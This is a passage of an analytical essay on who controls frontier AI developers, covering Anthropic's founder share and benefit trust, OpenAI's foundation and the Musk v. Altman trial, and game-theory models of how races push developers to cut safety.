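Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC on how to use the F share, regardless of how much Anthropic stock they own, so Dario Amodei has no more say there than any other founder. Any four of the seven can direct the share. Combined with their own Class A stock, it would give those four about 56.5 per cent of the votes, enough to defeat the other three founders and every outside investor together.

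If the founders cannot form a majority, the F share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. For example, one founder might have left and the remaining six might divide three against three over a merger. If 60 per cent of the public's Class A votes favoured the merger, 60 per cent of the F share's votes would be cast for it too, so the outside investors would decide the matter.

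The F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the whole 50.1 per cent, and if only three were left, two of them could presumably direct it. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away 98 per cent of his or her shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. This is likely to matter because all seven founders have promised to give away most of their stock.

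### The trust and the people who can overrule it

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to hold the directors to that purpose. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their single Class T share lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders use their F share to choose the other three.

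The trust has the strongest formal power over the chief executive. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it could elect four directors who would. This is a real check that Meta and SpaceX lack. Whether anyone would use it depends on the trustees. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty in late October. The company says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety as well as security, policy and social enterprise, but none of these four made a career in AI safety. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

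The trust's power also exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's rules. Because one holder elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and does not need a fully independent nominating committee, the body that proposes new directors at most companies. According to KSL, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but the exemption has given an insider more influence over who sits on it.

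The security of a body that can dismiss the chief executive depends on the rules that protect it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change, or the trustees and the directors could do so until the trustees gained the power to elect a board majority. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the arrangement without the trustees, as a "failsafe" against them. The size of that majority would rise over time. Fortune (June 2026) described a paper that treated the investors' power to end the arrangement as the key difference from OpenAI.

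The F share changes who can use such a failsafe. It carries 50.1 per cent of the general votes, so if it counts in a vote to amend the trust, no supermajority can form without it and outside investors can no longer override the trustees by themselves. Thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares exist for limited votes of this kind. The number of these shares depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity, so an employee who pledged none would have little say.

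Suppose that Amodei wants to train a model that the trustees consider too dangerous, and they elect four directors so that the board will replace him. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees could fight back by changing the trust's powers. Both groups work for Amodei or alongside him, and both own stock whose price might fall if he left. The trustees would therefore need support among the staff as well as the formal right to choose four directors. The check is weaker than it appears from the Class T share alone, but the founders could not sack the trustees without persuading the employees too.

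When the founders' share expires, the Class E shares expire with it. Public shareholders would then have most of the general votes, but the trust would still choose most of the directors through its own share, which has no expiry date. The board also divides at that point into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats come up for election each year.

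### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI has no founder with supervoting shares. After a restructuring in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 per cent of the for-profit company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Staff and other investors owned the remaining 47 per cent, and by the end of the year SoftBank had about 11 per cent of the company. OpenAI has since sold many more shares, including in the March 2026 round, so holders who didn't buy any now own a smaller percentage.

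The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the for-profit company, a public benefit corporation, but its power comes from its sole right to appoint the company's directors and remove them at any time. One of the Foundation's committees can also halt the release of a model on safety grounds. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company but could not choose the board, so its influence, like that of Anthropic's partners, depends on its contracts.

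Altman has said that he owns no shares in OpenAI, while Greg Brockman, its president and a fellow founder, has a stake worth billions of dollars. Altman's authority comes from his job as chief executive rather than from ownership, and the board can remove him, as the non-profit's directors briefly did in November 2023.

The Foundation can hardly provide an independent check on the company's directors when its own board consists mostly of the same people. Nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards when the new structure took effect, and the Foundation's directors choose their own successors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have some leverage because they negotiated conditions for the restructuring. But one critic, who said Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants", told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to them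 for changes should the structure get in the way of a stock market listing.

### The case for founder control and the case against it

Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities. A fund that plans to sell its shares next quarter has reason to oppose a delay whose benefits, if any, go to the public. At an ordinary company, enough such investors could vote out the directors who ordered the delay. Founder control removes that threat, and Anthropic has told investors that its founders are unusually well suited to look after its mission.

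The F share also blocks a hostile takeover. A bidder could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose each general vote by 49.9 to 50.1. UA.News reports in *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the structure could hinder unwanted mergers and attempts to remove directors. This is an advantage for a company that worries about dangerous technology reaching the wrong owner. The trust alone would keep a bidder from taking over the board, but under the 2023 rules a bidder with enough stock might have been able to abolish the trust. The F share prevents this, which is the best argument for adding it.

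Supporters can also point to returns. In Ritter's data, technology companies with two or more classes of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. However, the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so that promise may explain both the votes and the returns. Three years is also a short time to judge a form of control that can last for decades. And returns measure what investors earned, so the public can learn little from them about how carefully a company handled a danger to other people.

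However, the shares that protect a founder who wants to delay a dangerous model also protect one who wants to release it early, and they shut out patient investors along with impatient ones. If Zuckerberg or Musk made a terrible decision about AI, the other shareholders could complain, sell their shares or perhaps sue, but they could not remove him. The founders' interests may also diverge from everyone else's as their stakes shrink. A controller who owns 2 per cent of a company bears only $2 of every $100 that his mistakes cost its shareholders.

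The duty to serve a public purpose is only a limited check on those who control a company. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce that duty if together they own at least $2 million of its stock, far less than the billions that Texas law lets SpaceX require. But customers, workers and the general public can't sue, and the law gives directors wide freedom in how they balance shareholders' interests against those of others.

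Anthropic's founders have secured their independence from investors' votes, but competition still limits what they can do with it. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. That pressure comes from other developers and from Anthropic's commitments to buy compute, not from shareholders. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, so it can ignore the markets for a while, but not indefinitely.

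Formal ownership and voting power at each company are as follows. The figures for Meta and Alphabet date from early 2025. Musk's 36 per cent is the smallest stake that would give him the reported 85 per cent of votes.

| Company and chief executive | Economic stake of those in control | Their votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, about 14 per cent | About 61 per cent | The board, which Zuckerberg elects |
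| Alphabet: Sundar Pichai | Page and Brin, about 6 per cent | About 52 per cent together | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
| SpaceX: Elon Musk | Musk, at least 36 per cent | About 85 per cent | The board, most of which Musk elects |
| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | Seven founders, about 13 per cent | About 61 per cent together | The board; the trust elects four of its seven members |
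| OpenAI: Sam Altman | OpenAI Foundation, about 26 per cent in October 2025 and less since; Altman, none | The Foundation appoints every director | The board, whose members the Foundation can remove |

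## How rivalry decided who controls the developers

Page, Brin and Zuckerberg had their extra votes long before their companies had much to do with advanced AI. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI started those younger companies partly because they distrusted whoever was ahead at the time. One explanation of who controls these companies is a cycle in which somebody fears what a rival would do with advanced AI and founds a competing developer. The new developer needs a great deal of capital, which brings in investors and leads to a dispute about who will be in charge. Whoever wins then looks dangerous to somebody else, who founds another developer.

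If this explanation is right, people who act on the race argument help create the race. However, people also start companies because they want to run something or get rich, and big computers are expensive whether or not anyone is racing.

Demis Hassabis and two partners founded DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. The founders wanted Google's money and computers but also some protection against Google, so they made an ethics board a condition of the sale. According to press reports in 2021, they later spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, similar to a non-profit's, until Google ended the talks. By then Google had owned the laboratory for years and had little to lose by refusing.

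### A counterweight to Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. In his email Altman already states premise 1, and he assumes that it matters who is first.

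A month later Altman proposed that five people should govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would use the technology "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all". That December, Altman wrote in a draft of the public announcement that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". His private plan would have moved the final say from Google's controllers to five people he chose.

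Competition made OpenAI more expensive from the start. Musk wanted to announce far more than $100 million, because a smaller sum would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He settled on $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counter-offers to the whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000, to $275,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

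OpenAI raised much less than the announced sum. According to a company post reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million, and other donors together gave over $90 million.

The founders also began to retreat from openness, which had been their main answer to how OpenAI would differ from Google. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to the group that it would make sense to be "less open" as they got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". If OpenAI was going to keep its most powerful work to itself, the case for preferring it to Google depended on who ran it.

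### Musk's terms and the refusal

In 2017 OpenAI's researchers concluded that they needed much bigger computers. Hundreds of chips could now work together on a single experiment, and Sutskever told Musk that this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year. A non-profit could raise that much, but he also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially and thought that AGI might require up to $10 billion of it.

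That summer the founders, including Musk, agreed to set up a for-profit company. Musk brought a second rival into the discussion by forwarding an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this was perhaps "another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed and set out a path from non-profit to for-profit to "Government project", with two question marks for the date of the last step.

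The founders then fell out over who would control the new company. Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the equity and the post of chief executive. In an email to Sutskever that September, he also proposed that he appoint four directors and that the other three founders get one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, which would reduce his four seats to a third or a quarter of the total.

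His own rules made that dilution uncertain. A new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, or six votes on a board of seven, so Musk's four appointees could have rejected every candidate and kept their majority indefinitely. According to Ortutay's report for the Associated Press, Musk testified in 2026 that his stake would have shrunk as the company took on shareholders, as it had at Tesla, while OpenAI maintained that it had no assurance of this. Altman told the jury that Musk would not sign a contract to limit his control to the early days. When the others asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

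On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman under the heading "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and for that reason they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

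The objection in this letter applies to any founder, because it concerns what a controller could do, whatever his intentions. Altman made the same point at the trial. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. But a founder who says this about Musk needs another reason why a small group, or a different founder, should have control instead.

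Brockman gave the jury a more heated version. He said that Musk demanded a majority stake, citing his business experience, and wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. "In the end, he needed full control," Brockman said, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). In The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*, he describes Musk storming out after the others refused him absolute control, and adds, "I actually thought he was going to hit me." Brockman was a defendant with a fortune at stake, so his word alone would be weak evidence. The emails from 2017 support him on Musk's demands for equity and control, but they do not settle what happened in the room.

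### Raising billions without Musk

By January 2018 Musk thought that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who ran AI at Tesla, told him that DeepMind had cost about $250 million to run in 2016, excluding compute, and might now cost $500 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of Alphabet's profit. OpenAI raised roughly a quarter of that $500 million in all its years as a non-profit. Karpathy also argued that a laboratory that could not keep up but went on publishing its research would be helping Google "for free". He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales would pay for it.

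Musk and Karpathy both worked for Tesla, which stood to gain a leading laboratory. In documents it selected and published during the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) adds that the proposal came with a $1 billion budget, but that OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

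OpenAI's answer, in March 2019, was a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Each investor could get back at most a fixed multiple of what they had put in:

maximum payout = investment × cap

The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so an investment of $10 million could return up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the non-profit would take the other $500 million. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A year earlier, Altman had discussed a cap of 50 times with a group of large companies. The two caps were meant for different investors and may not be comparable, but a cap of 100 times still allowed for a great deal of greed.

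The structure worked as a way to raise money. Microsoft had been a supplier since 2016, when it offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and $13 billion in all by 2023. OpenAI had avoided giving any one person a majority, so its fundraising shows that a frontier developer could raise billions without accepting Musk's terms.

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI itself would judge which projects qualified, and the charter also committed it to being at the cutting edge.

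### OpenAI's rivals and its board

The next challenge came from inside OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes Anthropic as the creation of seven former OpenAI leaders. They left in the winter of 2020–21, after Microsoft had become OpenAI's main investor. Their stated doubts about OpenAI's approach to safety fit the pattern, with OpenAI now in the role Google had played in 2015. There is much less evidence of what the seven wanted, though, because most of the published emails passed through Musk, who had left the board almost three years before they quit.

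Anthropic then needed capital too, and raised a good deal of it from Google. This made Google, which OpenAI's founders had meant to offset, a part-owner of OpenAI's closest competitor.

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman. They had the legal power to do it, and none of the investors could outvote them. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later told the jury of their concerns about his truthfulness. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, changed sides. Altman was back within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

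In 2017 Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that a company on the way to AGI would be "much more important than any individual". Later events supported Musk's view. A rival employer with money and computers can make a board's formal powers nearly useless, because the staff can leave and rebuild much of the company elsewhere. The employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares at a high price, and a collapse would have cost many of them a fortune, so their threat to leave is poor evidence of whose account of Altman they believed.

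OpenAI's need for capital then led it to change its structure again. SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in 2025, which could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI first planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Altman told employees that May that capped profits had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. In effect, he cited the arrival of rivals as a reason to remove a limit on investors' returns. The conversion to a public benefit corporation went through in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

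Musk had meanwhile founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard his lawsuit, as remarking that Musk, "despite these risks", was building a company "in the exact same space". By the time of the trial he had merged xAI into SpaceX, giving the rocket company the role that he and Karpathy had once planned for Tesla. He also had the majority that his OpenAI co-founders had refused him.

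### What the court decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the case was tried in Oakland from late April to mid-May 2026. He had given OpenAI about $38 million and accused them of "stealing a charity". The claims that reached the jury were breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit company, and award the non-profit up to $134 billion or $150 billion, depending on the report.

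On 18 May, after less than two hours, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. The jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026). The court therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI had held Musk's gifts in a charitable trust, whether its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, or whether they had unjustly enriched themselves.

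Statutes of limitations give a claimant a fixed number of years to sue. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. A claim failed if the harm came before its date. Musk testified that he learned how far OpenAI had departed from its mission only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the for-profit company and Microsoft's first $1 billion had been public since 2019. The emails support their argument, because Altman sent Musk a draft of the capped-profit announcement in March 2019. Musk's only request was that Altman make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit company.

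The court never had to rule on OpenAI's other defences. In an October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that no charitable trust existed, and that Musk had no right to sue over one because he had not made the cash donations himself. Much of his money had come through an intermediary. The judge let the case go to trial in January 2026, but she decided only that there was enough evidence for a jury to consider. State attorneys general normally enforce charitable trusts, and it is still an open question whether a donor can challenge the conversion of a non-profit AI laboratory.

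Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. "This one is not over," his lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers a July notice of appeal in a separate case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. International Business Times' account from that summer still describes the appeal over the charity only as promised. That appeal would be hard to win because appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, also thought that such findings are very rarely open to appeal.

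### Whether rivalry explains it

The early messages are the best evidence that fear of a rival was a real motive. Altman wrote his in private, before there was a company to defend or shares to sell. But he was also trying to recruit Musk, who was known to worry about Google, and may have chosen his words to appeal to him. The founding team's pay is harder to dismiss. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, would probably have gone to Facebook if he had cared only about money. Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered him about $1.25 million a year, according to an email from Brockman in *OpenAI Email Archives*, when the founding salary was $275,000 plus some Y Combinator stock.

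By 2017 money had become important to at least two of them. In "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had not pressed Musk on control because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman asked in his journal that year, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In a November entry, he wrote that if they were "doing b-corp" three months after committing to a non-profit, "then it was a lie". Because these admissions go against his own interest, they deserve more weight than what either side said in court.

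Brockman also testified that his stake is now worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to Newsday (2026). Nobody could have counted on that sum in 2017, so it is much weaker evidence of his motives at the time than the journal. The profit motive also does not explain why the two men risked the deal by writing to Musk, since they had been about to accept it and thought their equity was good enough.

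The race is harder to separate from the cost of the research. Sutskever compared AI to physics, where even clever physicists can't learn how the universe works with a particle accelerator that is too small. OpenAI would have needed large computers even without competitors. But in the same email he wanted OpenAI to have the best results every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", which only makes sense against a competitor. Karpathy's figures are entirely about keeping up with Google.

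A laboratory with no rival could have bought its computers more slowly. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman thought OpenAI could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations with a determined effort, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Holden Karnofsky, who directed a large philanthropic fund, had possibly hinted at more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, and Altman mentioned $100 million. Donations on this scale would have paid for several years of the work planned in 2017, but not for a contest with Alphabet. The race explains the hurry, and probably why OpenAI turned to private investors when it did, though it might have needed them eventually anyway.

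Rivalry explains much less about who got control. Musk said he wanted a majority because of his experience and, according to Brockman, because of Mars. Neither reason has to do with beating Google. Sutskever and Brockman could not work out why Altman wanted to be chief executive. They told him that his reasons kept changing and asked whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation". The emails contain no answer from him. Brockman also testified that Musk resented the others' requests for more equity, according to Piedmont Exedra. Some of this was an ordinary quarrel between founders, of a kind that also happens in companies without a serious rival.

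There is little evidence for testing the competing explanations on the later founders. Musk's decision to start xAI is explained equally well by fear of OpenAI, a wish to be in charge or a wish to profit. The lawsuit doesn't settle which, since he had reasons to sue both as a wronged donor and as a competitor. Anthropic provides slightly more evidence about the link from capital to founder control. Its founders had no extra votes until the company prepared to go public, and by then investors had already paid more than $140 billion to fund its part in the race.

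## What formal models of a race predict

OpenAI's founders hurried to look for money because they feared Google. Developers who fear a rival may also take more risks, but outsiders can seldom tell what a company would have done without competitors. Economists and political scientists therefore study races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

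### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers are racing to build advanced AI, and each has to choose whether to be careful or hasty without seeing the other's choice. The chance of a disaster that ruins both is 10 per cent if a careful developer wins and 40 per cent if a hasty one does. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, because testing takes time, and two developers that make the same choice are equally likely to win. Real races are less clear-cut, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that delays a model for extra testing may lose business to less cautious competitors.

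Each developer values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at v, which lies between 0 and 1. A developer with v = 0.9 considers a safe win by its rival almost as good as its own, while one with v = 0 considers it as bad as a disaster. The table gives a developer's expected payoff, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
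|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 0.9 × (1 + v) ÷ 2 = 0.45(1 + v) | 0.6v |
| Developer is hasty | 0.6 | 0.6 × (1 + v) ÷ 2 = 0.3(1 + v) |

If the rival is hasty, the developer does better to be hasty too, since 0.3(1 + v) is larger than 0.6v whenever v is below 1. The risk of disaster is 40 per cent either way, and by hurrying it at least wins half the time. If the rival is careful, haste pays when:

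0.6 > 0.45(1 + v), or v < 1/3

Below 1/3, then, hurrying is each developer's best choice whatever its rival does. Both hurry, although each would get 50% more if both took care. Between 1/3 and 1, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to take care and also for both to hurry, meaning that in either case neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone.

Which of the two happens depends on how much each developer trusts its rival to be careful. Suppose that v is 0.5. If the rival is careful, care is worth 0.675 to a developer and haste is worth 0.6. If the rival is hasty, care is worth 0.3 and haste is worth 0.45. Care therefore gains 0.075 in the first case and loses 0.15 in the second, so a developer should take care only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will.

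Extra developers make haste more tempting. If n developers are all careful, each wins only one time in n, whereas one that switches to haste is certain to win. The switch pays when:

0.6 > 0.9 × [1 + (n − 1)v] ÷ n, or v < (2n − 3) ÷ (3n − 3)

The threshold is 1/3 for two developers, 1/2 for three and 5/9 for four. A developer that values a rival's safe success at half its own (v = 0.5) could stay careful against one rival but not against three. The threshold rises toward 2/3 as the number of developers grows but never reaches it, so a developer with v above 2/3 would never be the first to hurry, however many competitors it had.

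Premise 3 of the race argument, that this developer would use its position better than its rivals, is a reason to set v low. If two developers each believe they would use the position better than the other, at least one is wrong, but both will hurry. Rendall and colleagues expect something similar of governments, whose officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

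### Capability, safety and enmity

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), treats safety as a sliding scale rather than a choice between care and haste. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

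A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. The payoff 1 − e corresponds to v.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. All of them then choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Each extra win is worth se to it, the difference between succeeding itself and letting a rival succeed. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

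se ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ ÷ (en), or zero if μ is at least en. Enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear only as a product, so halving either one lowers the risk by the same amount.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk. Writing D for en − e + 1, the risk of disaster is:

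- 1 − nμ ÷ [(n + 1)D], if μ is below D
- D^n ÷ [(n + 1)μ^n], if μ is D or more

If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to s − Δ. This is worth doing only if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win, which means only if s is above Δ ÷ e. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ ÷ e, and the closer the race, the more it cuts. The risk is:

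- 1 − μ ÷ [e(n + 1)], if μ is below e
- the same plus (μ − e)^(n + 1) ÷ [e(n + 1)μ^n], if μ is e or more

These formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Their own capability | 33 per cent | 67 per cent | 44 per cent |
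| Everybody's capability | 42 per cent | 67 per cent | 45 per cent |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. In that case, and when every team's capability is known to all, adding teams always raises the risk unless it is already zero. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. For example, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

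### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability:

exp(mk₁) ÷ [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

Here m measures how decisive a lead is. With m at 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and as m grows, the chance that any lead wins approaches certainty. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. But knowing a rival's capability is riskier than not knowing it only when m is high, above about 6 in the paper's main illustration. In less decisive races, this knowledge mainly leads states to compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart.

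Openness looks better still when developers can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both risk disaster whenever the leading AI gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, and in between either can happen, as in the two-developer game. A firm that can hide its progress until release can build a lead before its rival reacts, so secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Real developers also watch one another for years, so this model is a better guide to transparency than one in which each team chooses once.

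A race can be more dangerous when one side lags than when the sides are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind, but not hopelessly, may gamble on a technology it barely understands if it badly wants to avoid losing. Catching up can make it more cautious, because it can then compete with a safer version. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who lagged in a race game also chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models on a similar game and found that they followed more extreme strategies than people did, so the results may depend as much on who plays as on the rules.

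Making a technology safer can also raise the total risk. In the two-developer game with v at 0.4, both developers can stay careful, and the risk is 10 per cent. If a safety discovery cuts the danger of a hasty win from 40 to 30 per cent, haste against a careful rival becomes worth 0.7, while care is still worth 0.63. Both developers then hurry, and the risk triples to 30 per cent. Stafford and colleagues find the same effect in an example with low enmity and one state ahead. Neither state uses the technology's most powerful version at that stage when doing so carries a risk above about 20 per cent, but both always use it when the risk is below about 17 per cent. Further safety improvements then reduce the total risk, because both states are already using that version.

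Rules might prevent this, but they do not help in every race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study developers who copy whichever behaviour pays best. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. When the prize is near, the developers as a group do better with safety if:

p > 1 − 1 ÷ s

But safe behaviour spreads by itself only if:

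p > 1 − 1 ÷ (3s)

The 3 comes from how the prize is shared. An unsafe developer takes all of it from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, a total of 1.5. A safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so its total is a third as large. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, developers hurry against their common interest, and rules help. Above 78 per cent, they take care even without rules. Han and colleagues conclude that below 33 per cent, rules sacrifice useful progress. But they count only benefits to developers, and a bystander might well want rules at a risk of 20 per cent.

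### A race with numbers attached

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but may cost the lab the commercial prize. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard, a measure of accumulated danger, by at least:

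Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards. In the contest term, κ measures how far a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at one half, the sum is 8.25 per cent. If a common rule bound all three labs to the same pace, they would accept the extra month for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent, because none would fall behind the others.

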